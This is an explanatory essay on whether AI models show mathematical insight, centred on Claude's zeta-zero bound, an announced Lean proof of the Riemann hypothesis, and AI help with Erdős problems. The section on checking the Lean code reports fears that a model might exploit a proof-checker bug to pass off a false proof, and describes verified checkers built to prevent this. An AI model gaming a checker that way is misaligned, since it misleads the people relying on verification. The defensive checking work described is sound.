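In March, Tao told Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. He doubted that a fully autonomous attempt was the right approach, but he could imagine smart people solving such a problem with extremely powerful AI tools. He also expected AI to get lucky on a few prestigious problems by finding a shortcut that everyone else had missed.

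By October he was sceptical that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis. According to Zador, he said on a podcast that the problem still needed something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Tao (2026) wrote in *Math 2.0*, his slides for a lecture that month, that AI could now solve many open problems once thought difficult, but that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure".

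Levent Alpöge announced the proof five weeks after the podcast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035.

The October forecast was badly wrong about timing. Alpöge used an unreleased model, as Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and Tao might cite this in his defence, but most listeners would not take "something beyond current AI" to mean a stronger version of an existing system. His March remarks were more accurate, since the proof came from a mathematician working with a very powerful tool and, in Alpöge's account, began with combining two different ideas from a simpler setting.

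The result counts against only one of the wider view's two explanations, neglect and breadth. Neglect explains the early Erdős problems well, but it can't explain this result, because the Riemann hypothesis was not neglected. People had also named it in advance as a test, so nobody picked it out afterwards because a model happened to solve it. Breadth could still explain the result, since the route may have passed through more fields than any one person could search.

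### Telling search from insight

Blind search cannot account for the results, because there are too many paths. With ten options at every step, the agents in the Navier–Stokes run could have tested every proof of 11 steps but not every proof of 12, even if each of their 130 billion tokens had tested an entire path. So models must be rejecting most bad options before they try them, and a system that reliably does this has at least some of what Gowers calls nose. The same objection applies to the chess analogy. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers to compare the proof with Move 37, a move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that professionals first took for a mistake. AlphaGo also used search, but it had learned which moves were worth searching.

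People also make discoveries by searching. Patel suggested to Tao that Johannes Kepler resembled a language model set to produce unusually random output, because he spent about 20 years trying relationships between the planets' orbits, including some based on musical harmony, before he found his third law. Tao accepted much of this but added that Kepler's guesses were useful only because Tycho Brahe had collected data precise enough to test them. Historians credit Kepler with insight despite his failed guesses.

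If the difference is one of degree, it should be measurable. The most direct evidence would be complete logs of successful and failed runs, including how many approaches a system tried before one worked. Claude's work on the zeta function, with 650 failed approaches before one succeeded, looks like search. Many of the results in OpenAI's October release look less like search, because they came from one prompt to one agent. Researchers could also rerun a system with a hundredth of the attempts. It should lose most of its successes if it depends on volume, but keep many of them if it has good judgement.

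Gowers proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature, and checking whether the problems they solve have something in common. The models need shielding because an idea that seems deep may be copied from a mathematician. A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would persuade him without an experiment. The cap-set proof far surpassed the previous bounds with a method unlike anything he had considered, and mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do.

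## The view that models already produce new ideas

Some mathematicians think that models have already produced new ideas, though perhaps none as surprising as the cap-set proof. Arul Shankar said so of the unit distance result in May 2026. In August, two mathematicians outside Anthropic made similar remarks about Claude's improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, says in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem needed a "new real idea" and that Claude's result seems to provide one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took the result as further evidence that AI can do interesting research, not just solve specific problems people give it.

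Supporters of this view argue that a model that puts known tools to a new use has had an idea, in the ordinary sense of the word, just as a person would have. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, contains an idea even though it uses only multiplication and addition, which his readers already knew.

But new combinations are easy to produce, and most are worthless. The argument is strongest when specialists wanted a result, knew the tools and still could not get it, because their failure is evidence that the combination was not obvious. The zeta result is a good case for this test because there is a detailed record of both the specialists' attempts and Claude's.

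### The quantity and its record

The zeros that matter for the primes all lie in a vertical strip, and Riemann's line runs up the middle of it. Because there are infinitely many zeros, mathematicians look at those up to a given height and try to prove what minimum share must lie on the line as the height grows without limit. Even a proof that this share approaches 100 percent would leave room for exceptions. Perfect squares, for example, become so rare among larger whole numbers that the share of non-squares approaches 100 percent, yet there are infinitely many squares.

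G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, but his result does not show what proportion of them do. The table lists the record proportions since then, as given in Lamzouri (2026), *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, and Claude (2026), *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

| Year | Found by | Proven minimum share on the line |
|---|---|---|
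| 1942 | Selberg | some positive share, small and not worked out |
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/3 |
| 1989 | Conrey | 2/5 |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | slightly more than 5/12, or 41.7 percent |
| 2026 | Claude | 67.25 percent |

(Anthropic's figure of 41.6 percent for the old record is 5/12 with the later digits cut off.)

Norman Levinson's method multiplies the zeta function by a second function that evens out zeta's size near the line. Every record from 1974 to 2020 came from refining this method, and the refinements added about eight percentage points in total. Claude instead started from a different line of work, which had never produced an unconditional record of this kind because it assumed the Riemann hypothesis.

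### Montgomery's argument and the missing step

A zero can count more than once, as 0 does for the equation x² = 0. The number of times it counts is called its multiplicity, and a zero that counts once is called simple. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple.

He gave every pair of zeros a weight, which is 1 if the two zeros coincide and is never negative. Using facts about primes, he calculated that the weights of all the pairs add up to about 4N/3, where N is the number of zeros. A zero of multiplicity m accounts for m² coinciding pairs, so the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most 4N/3. Now consider the number 2m − m². It is 1 for a simple zero, 0 for a double one and negative for anything higher, so its total over all the distinct zeros cannot exceed the number of simple zeros. This gives

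**simple zeros ≥ 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3**

Montgomery needed the Riemann hypothesis only to ensure that no weight is negative. Each weight depends on the difference between two zeros, and it is the square of a real number if all the zeros lie on one vertical line. Otherwise, the difference can have a horizontal part, and the weight can then be negative and cancel other weights.

Specialists had removed half of this difficulty by 2024. Farzad Aryan, and then Siegfried Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh, proved that the total is still 4N/3 without assuming the hypothesis. In *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, Goldston and Suriajaya (2025) then showed that removing the hypothesis from the rest of Montgomery's proof would establish that two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the line. *Zeta Zeros in a narrow vertical box* (Goldston and Suriajaya, March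 2026) gave a simple proof for the case in which every zero lies very close to the line. A better choice of weight could not remove the remaining difficulty because, as Lamzouri explains, no suitable function except a constant stays non-negative for every possible difference.

Five months before Claude's result, specialists had published the question and knew what the answer should be and exactly which step was missing.

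### Counting squares

Claude worked around the missing step by using a quadratic form, an expression made of squares and products, such as x² − y². A change of coordinates can make a form look very different, but it never changes the number of positive squares or the number of negative ones.

A formula of André Weil's gives a quadratic form that mathematicians can calculate in two ways, from the zeros or from the primes. Claude restricted this form to about N carefully spaced functions, which turned it into a matrix with about N rows and N columns. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side at the same height, and the two kinds of zero leave different marks on the matrix:

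- A zero on the line contributes one positive square.
- A pair off the line contributes one positive square and one negative square.

Enrico Bombieri pointed out in 2000 that the negative squares count the pairs off the line. Nobody can get that count from the primes, but the primes do give two totals, called the first and second moments. The eigenvalues of the matrix, which measure the sizes of its squares, add up to N. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to 4N/3, which is Montgomery's total again.

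Claude first used them to prove that at least half the zeros are on the line. Let s be the number of distinct zeros on the line and p the number of pairs off it. If numbers add up to N and their squares add up to 4N/3, then at least 3N/4 of them must be positive, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each positive eigenvalue requires its own positive square, so s + p ≥ 3N/4. Each pair is two zeros, so s + 2p ≤ N. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives s ≥ N/2.

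To reach two thirds, Claude treated the two kinds of positive square differently. For any number x, x² is at least 2x − 1 and also at least 4x − 4, because (x − 1)² and (x − 2)² cannot be negative. Suppose the eigenvalues from the zeros on the line add up to A, and those from the pairs off the line add up to B. Applying 2x − 1 to the first group and 4x − 4 to the positive eigenvalues in the second group gives

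**s ≥ 2A + 4B − 4p − 4N/3**

Since A + B = N, the first three terms on the right equal 4N − 2(A + 2p). A is no larger than the number of zeros on the line, so A + 2p is at most N. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3, as in Montgomery's argument.

Because the two groups of squares overlap, this is not yet the whole proof. The inequality must also be proved for matrices, where one group can partly cancel the other. Claude proved it using a theorem of John von Neumann's, and *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, a five-page note for experts from Anthropic's mathematicians, contains another proof. A better choice of functions lowers the 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the bound from 66.7 to 67.25 percent. Grouping the squares slightly differently shows that all of these zeros are also simple.

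Earlier authors had tried to isolate the coinciding pairs and discard the rest, which is only safe if the rest is non-negative. In this argument the weights between different zeros can still be negative, but that no longer matters because Claude kept the whole matrix and counted its squares. Anthropic describes the new step as the "courage to treat the entire space", with the positive and negative parts together. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, the version that the two Anthropic mathematicians checked and condensed, Alpöge and Furman (2026) say only that they know of no earlier proof that combined these counts with a second-moment calculation.

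### How the two steps came about

According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, released with its announcement, nothing in the final argument traces back to the first session, in which 650 approaches failed. That session left 106 fragments that had survived its own review. Jarred Sumner, the employee who ran the sessions, asked Claude to resume and take a leap of faith. Claude went through the fragments and answered that none was even a partial proof, and that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder".

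The model agreed to try anyway. One copy coordinated the others and gave them written briefs. Of the 60 it launched, 30 were unsuccessful attempts on the hypothesis (two of them cancelled before they ran), 13 were referees, and two found the decisive steps. Most of the rest produced side results.

Both decisive agents departed from their briefs. The coordinator asked the first to find an upper limit on the number of negative squares, since that would limit the number of zeros off the line. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces this agent's notes. Within an hour, the agent worked out that the quantity in its brief would be zero in every range it could compute, so a limit on it would be useless. It built some numerical tests, and about an hour and a half later it wrote out the opposite approach, counting the positive squares from below. It then listed the ways it might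 be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new".

The coordinator also expected an error, and it assigned three referees to look for errors in different parts of the argument without seeing one another's work. One referee tested the method on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. A faulty argument might have placed too many of these functions' zeros on the line, but the method passed the test.

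Sumner then typed "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator told one agent to improve the choice of functions, which raised the bound only from 50 to 50.66 percent. It told another agent about Montgomery's inequality for multiplicities, but advised it to look at third and higher moments. That agent found the matrix inequality instead, and a software fault stopped it minutes after it had saved the proof. The coordinator read the file, checked the proof and restarted the agent. One referee was nearly certain of the inequality but gave the full result only about a 40 percent chance of holding. The coordinator concluded that a person should read the work next.

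Searching widely clearly contributed to Claude's success, since about 30 lines of attack failed and the coordinator could not tell beforehand which would work. But neither decisive step came from trying a method on a list. In the first, an agent saw that a failed calculation was useful when reversed, which is close to what Gowers calls "nose", whereas an agent that only followed its instructions would have reported another failure.

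### Known tools that nobody had combined

The usual objection is that Claude only put existing papers together, and the best evidence for it is in Ye's *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026). Both main ingredients were available in 2000. Bombieri had the method of counting squares, and M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu had a way of handling Montgomery's total without the Riemann hypothesis. All three happened to be at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that spring. Ye proves that someone could have obtained the same bound then by combining their papers.

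Ye's paper shows that the proof needed no tool from after 2000. This makes the result less impressive as a technical achievement, but it arguably strengthens the case that it took an idea. Missing tools would have explained the long delay, but the tools were all available at one institute in one semester, and for 26 years nobody thought to use them together. Ye also had the advantage of knowing that the combination works, and still had to prove an inequality to join the two older papers into a proof. That inequality serves the same purpose as Claude's.

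Goldston and Suriajaya had been publishing on this very question in the last few of those 26 years, and they had not found the step even though they already had the total. Few people may have been looking before then. As far as anyone has found, Claude's step does not appear in the earlier literature, and Maynard's remark suggests that it made the result possible, so it has a good claim to be a new idea.

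The idea was still fairly small. The inequality can be proved in a few lines, and the rest of the argument comes from people. Lamzouri, who calls the result a breakthrough, also found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. In September, Lamzouri published a simpler proof that replaces the matrix with one inequality about functions. This proof gives the same 67.25 percent and two estimates that Claude's paper lacks, including that at least 88.76 percent of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both.

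Other specialists took up the result quickly. Wang (2026), in *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, studied zeros in short intervals, and *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) and *Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (2026) both cite Claude's paper. These papers study problems closely related to the original, so they do not make the idea a new theory.

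### A bound with a ceiling

Maynard also said that, even on a very optimistic view, these approaches offer no path to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude's paper agrees and explains why. The proof uses only limited information about how pairs of zeros are spaced, and no proof that uses the same information in the same way can guarantee more than about 68.2 percent. Reaching 70 percent would require knowing more about the pairs than anyone has proved. This limit explains why Lamzouri and Ye both arrive at the same number as Claude, though their proofs are rather different.

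The objection is correct, but it concerns the idea's importance, not its novelty. The bounds of Selberg, Levinson and Conrey have not led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, yet number theorists regard them as major achievements.

The bound stood as a record for about three months. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that every zero lies on the critical line. The proof doesn't directly establish whether the zeros are simple, but Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had already proved that at least 19/27 of them (70.4 percent) are simple if the hypothesis is true. Their result no longer depends on an assumption, so it supersedes the part of Claude's theorem about simple zeros.

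### Relying on the developer's account

Outsiders do not have to trust Anthropic about the mathematics. Brian Conrey, who held the record from 1989, and Goldston read the paper and commented on it. The Lean proof states the theorem using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and adds no assumptions. Lamzouri and Ye have since proved the bound in other ways, and the company Axiom Math produced separate Lean certificates for Lamzouri's proof.

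The account of how Claude reached its result is much harder to check. All of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and nobody outside the company could repeat the run in August because the model was unreleased. Claude wrote the long narrative from its logs, and Anthropic warns that no human edited it. Outsiders also don't know how many other famous problems Anthropic's staff had tried in the same way without success.

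The record is more credible because it includes timestamps, the agents' mistakes and two places where the coordinator credited the wrong agent. Alpöge and Furman offer the full session transcript on request, with some internal identifiers removed. They also corrected a mistake about credit in Claude's literature search, noting that Aryan had proved part of the key total before Baluyot and colleagues.

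According to the record, Sumner also did slightly more than encourage. He suggested starting points for three of the early directions, all of which failed. He also set the target of two thirds, although the coordinator had predicted that request three minutes earlier. Neither of the decisive steps came from these contributions, so the work still counts as autonomous.

The largest gap in the record is Claude's private reasoning, which the exported log leaves out. The log contains what the agents wrote to files and the commands they ran. The first agent produced almost no output for 37 minutes before it wrote down the idea of counting positive squares, so nobody can follow how it got from the failed approach to the one that worked.

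## The view that insight means human understanding

Specialists could read Claude's argument about the zeta zeros, and they simplified it within weeks. Three months later, computers verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but no person could follow it.

De Toffoli and Duede hold that such a proof settles a question without giving insight, because insight is something people gain. Their view is older than language models.

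### Thurston and the four colour theorem

The geometer William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. He had learned this partly from his early career, when he proved so many theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly that other people left the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought.

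Thurston also discussed the four colour theorem, the usual example of a theorem whose proof nobody can check by hand. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map. Many mathematicians disliked the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem and that they wanted to understand why it is true.

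This precedent supports the view only in part, because a proof can rest on a clear idea and still contain more cases than anyone could read. Appel and Haken's strategy was to find a list of arrangements that no map can avoid, then show that none of them can appear in a smallest map needing five colors. That strategy can be stated in a sentence, and mathematicians had been developing it for decades.

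### Cohn's argument

The MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, restated the view a week after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution. (Technical debt is a programmer's term for the work that a quick fix leaves for later.)

Cohn starts from the premise that academic mathematics aims at understanding, and that answers are useful but secondary. Cohn thinks the obvious objection, that the rest of the world mostly needs answers, assumes a division of labour that doesn't work, in which outsiders send mathematicians a question and get back an answer without the reasons. People who lack the relevant understanding tend to ask the wrong question, and mathematicians working alone tend to offer answers nobody needed, so applied mathematics often takes close collaboration between people with different expertise.

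He then argues that people cannot absorb understanding passively. Students have to work through problems themselves, and professionals have to do the same with a colleague's discovery. The discoverer must write it up in a usable form, which can take a shocking amount of work, and the community then has to master it. If this fails, the discovery is "just words on a page". Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Cohn writes that even if the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for, because other mathematicians have not fully understood it.

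On this view, the main value of a solution is the insight it gives other people. Mathematicians publish open problems to invite others to work on them, and in return they expect whoever solves one to help others understand the solution and, where possible, to pose new problems. Cohn had tried for years to solve the problem whose solution won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. He considers her solution a gain for himself too, because it opened up work he could join.

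Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce what he calls "math slop", cryptic arguments full of unnecessary calculation. Reading it carefully can be miserable, and the profession gives little credit for doing so. People's own drafts are often like this at some stage, but people try to improve them.

Cohn also acknowledges that slop may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas", so his argument is compatible with the view that models already have new ideas. He objects that having one is only the first step. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's October papers as "atrociously written" despite some tremendous ideas.

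The step about usefulness is the most open to challenge, and the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to its strongest form. As Yates points out, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A correct proof of the hypothesis would make all of them unconditional, even if nobody understood the proof. Cohn's claim is more plausible for ordinary problems, where no such results depend on the answer.

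### The Fields medallists and two dissenters

Four days before Cohn's essay appeared, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists including Maynard and Viazovska. The signatories accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing solutions could damage that understanding. They add that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

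A famous solution used to be good evidence of a new idea because people could rarely find one without a new idea. If a machine can, the solution is weaker evidence, and anyone testing a model for insight has to inspect the proof. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving compelling new explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had.

Gowers (2026) agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, he accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, he instead discovered that repeatedly taking differences, starting with the sequence of cubes, soon produces the same number every time. But he objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, others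 solve problems in order to understand, and many are somewhere in between. He does not want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

András Juhász of Oxford objects more strongly, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He thinks research should advance public knowledge and understanding, and that whether researchers find the process rewarding is a separate matter. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but insist that the slow human process is what counts. He adds that most mathematicians seemed to value solving old problems more than building theories, and that people began to claim problems are only proxies once AI became good at solving them.

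The cancer analogy works well against people who want to ban AI from certain problems, who are Juhász's main target, but less well against Cohn. A drug can cure patients whose doctors don't know how it works, but most theorems have no effect until someone understands them well enough to use them. Juhász also defends AI proofs by arguing that people can check and read them, and so can study any new techniques in them. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, people could check it but not read it.

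### What Alpöge and Claude proved

According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge is a number theorist and junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic. On November 20 he posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. The interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two files contain the entire claim and the other 175,185 support them.

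The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that carry information about primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Every zero of these functions inside the critical strip also lies on the middle line. Alpöge expects the method to extend further.

He had planned since his student days to attempt the hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. By his account, he guided the work from the simpler setting where it began to a similar situation in the real problem, and from there Claude moved ahead of him.

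Their model was Sergei Stepanov's argument for function fields, a setting in which mathematicians proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. The aim there is to limit the number N of points on a curve. Stepanov's method constructs a function that is zero at every one of these points, with a high multiplicity m. If the function has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, then

**mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m**

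A high multiplicity makes this limit sharp. Mathematicians show that a zero has high multiplicity by differentiating the function repeatedly, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had recognised one of OpenAI's published arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, so he knew which part was missing.

The replacement was a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. In the proof, each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that will astonish other mathematicians.

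A timeline that Claude compiled starts on October 6, about six weeks before the announcement, with an early version of the Stepanov step. Alpöge admits that he published before mastering the mathematics around the proof. He has little expertise in the automorphic forms it uses, and he warns that his descriptions of Claude's parts paraphrase a summary that might make no sense. By Cohn's standard, even the human co-discoverer had only some of the insight.

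### How the argument fits together

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate concerns combinations of sums like this one:

**G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − x log x + (1 + γ)x**

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to x. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract roughly the value expected from the average density of primes, so G measures how far the primes depart from that average. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G. If the zero's horizontal position is β, the wave grows like x^β, so the waves together grow most slowly when all the zeros are on Riemann's line, where β is 1/2.

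The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suitable combinations of these sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds at every point in certain stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), which occur arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero to the right of the line would produce a wave that outgrows this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. Zeros come in mirror images across the line, so none lies to the left either.

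The limit is one-sided, so the proof never has to control how far the sums fall. Checkers have accepted the second and third steps separately, with the estimate as an assumption. The first step uses the theta lifts and technically demanding tools from several parts of number theory, so a search for a new idea should begin there.

### Checking 17 million lines

The archive contains about 17.4 million lines of Lean, seven times as many as Mathlib, and only one of its files has comments, according to Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report.

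Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explained why Lean code written by AI needs extra tests. Lean had recently had a bug that could let a false proof through, and people worried that a model might exploit such a bug to get credit for a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an agent try this without being told to. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, so he built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

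Con-leche was one of several programs that accepted the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, and dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib. They also ran the checkers on an exported copy that could not execute malicious instructions hidden in the source.

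Individual mathematicians repeated the checks, which did not require understanding the proof. Sutherland ran two independently written checkers, and both accepted the proof within hours of the announcement (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, ran one of the same checkers on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends, and it found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

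### Attempts to make it readable

Alpöge first produced an ordinary document. Its opening theorem began by explaining that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. He gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, decided it would be wrong to publish anything so unreadable, and released only the Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge called the figure a joke three days later. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

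Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything that the final theorems do not use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Luke Sernau of Anthropic then rewrote the whole proof with colleagues and Claude, and released two versions on November 25.

| Version | Files | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | 17.4 million |
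| Readable rewrite | 801 | about 300,000 |
| Compact rewrite | 792 | about 76,000 |

The readable version includes explanations and a guide to the code. Rubinstein found that the compact version proves the same five statements as the original, and six checkers accepted it.

Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematics has been harder. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language, but it doesn't prove any of them outright.

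*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* by Olga Holtz (2026) is the newest account. It appeared on December 2 and builds on Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz works with a weighted sum over inert primes, which are primes that remain prime in a larger number system. For example, 3 remains prime if we allow the square root of −1, but 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). She shows that it is enough to bound this sum from one side, on average, at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She also simplifies the remaining arithmetic estimate, but does not derive the bound it requires.

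Rubinstein and Holtz can both explain how a bound on the primes implies the Riemann hypothesis, which was the better-understood part, but neither gives a complete account of why the bound holds. Mathematicians clearly want one. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 for a talk by Thorne, a number theorist.

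Models contributed to both Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite. Cohn's observation that models explain badly fits the original release very well, but it may not stay true for long.

### Length and the missing explanation

The original proof is 17 million lines long, about 230 times as long as the compact rewrite, and both prove the same theorems. Most of the difference must come from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the first version, so its length doesn't show that the proof is brute force with no idea in it. Alpöge said he found the big number hilarious and had made no effort to keep the code short.

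Much of the original also consists of background. According to Jay, the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code, and the rest develops the tools it uses. Many of these tools are established theories that were not yet in Lean's library. An author writing for specialists could cite such theories instead of proving them again.

Jay estimated that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, using the original's ratio of lines to pages and the joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead lowers the estimate to about 310, though this may be too low because compact code fits more mathematics on each line. AI proofs can also be short, as in Claude's five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem.

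People who equate insight with understanding can reply that, whatever the proof's length, nobody understands all of it as of early December 2026. That is fair, but it describes the readers rather than the proof. If number theorists come to understand the proof in 2027, they will have gained an insight from the same code. The evidence so far supports the claim that the proof is not yet understood, but not the separate claim that it contains no idea.

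The second claim depends mainly on the estimate. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, while the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof". These remarks are compatible, because a new idea need not be a new theory. Both are provisional, since experts cannot judge which step made the result possible until they can follow the estimate.

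Alpöge's account supplies a candidate insight, the long chain of theta lifts that replaces multiplicity. To confirm it, specialists would have to write out the estimate in ordinary mathematics, simplify everything except the chain, and find that the chain is still essential. They would also have to search the literature for earlier uses of it. Using such chains to prove something new would make the case stronger. Another test of understanding would be to say which step of the proof fails for a function that resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line.

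In the opposite outcome, specialists would find that the chain was unnecessary or already known, and that the estimate came down to many separate calculations with no common reason behind them. The proof would establish a new result but contain no new idea. This would be worse than the four colour theorem, whose proof strategy people at least understood.

The speed of the simplification counts slightly against this. Mathematicians took two decades to cut the four colour theorem's list of arrangements by about two thirds, to 633, whereas Sernau's group cut the Riemann proof by more than 99 percent in five days. But the group may have removed mostly padding and repetition, and any new idea would be in the part that is still hard to explain.

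## Whether the decisive ideas came from the literature, from people or from the model

If specialists find a new idea in the Riemann proof, they will still have to work out where it came from. An idea is evidence of insight by a model only if the model supplied it. It may instead have come from the literature or from the people who chose the problem and wrote the prompts. Many solutions draw on all three sources, so it usually helps to trace each step of an argument separately.

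### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing a website that lists Erdős's problems when he noticed one that looked too easy to be open. In the past he had searched Google for a paper with the solution, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

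Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. This was useful because the Erdős problems website still listed the problems as open, but all the ideas came from the literature.

The mistake is easy to make because a problem can stay on such a list only because nobody has connected it with its solution. Some of the relevant papers never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089, though the paper's author hadn't realised it. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems on the list, and one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*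 (2026) recounts. That case is harder to classify because the model wrote a proof instead of citing one. It may have worked the proof out or remembered it from a page of contest solutions.

Tao and others now keep a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems that separates new solutions from rediscoveries. Scientific American reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two, a model found an original proof with little human input. A month later, Tao gave Patel a figure about half as large, probably because he left out problems whose solutions were found in the literature.

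*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes one of the new solutions. It calls the problem the first Erdős problem that an AI system was recognised as solving autonomously, with no earlier solution found "as of the date of this writing". The qualification is necessary because no search can rule out an older paper that already contains a solution. The problem was also minor and was solved with known methods, so the result was new but involved no obvious new idea.

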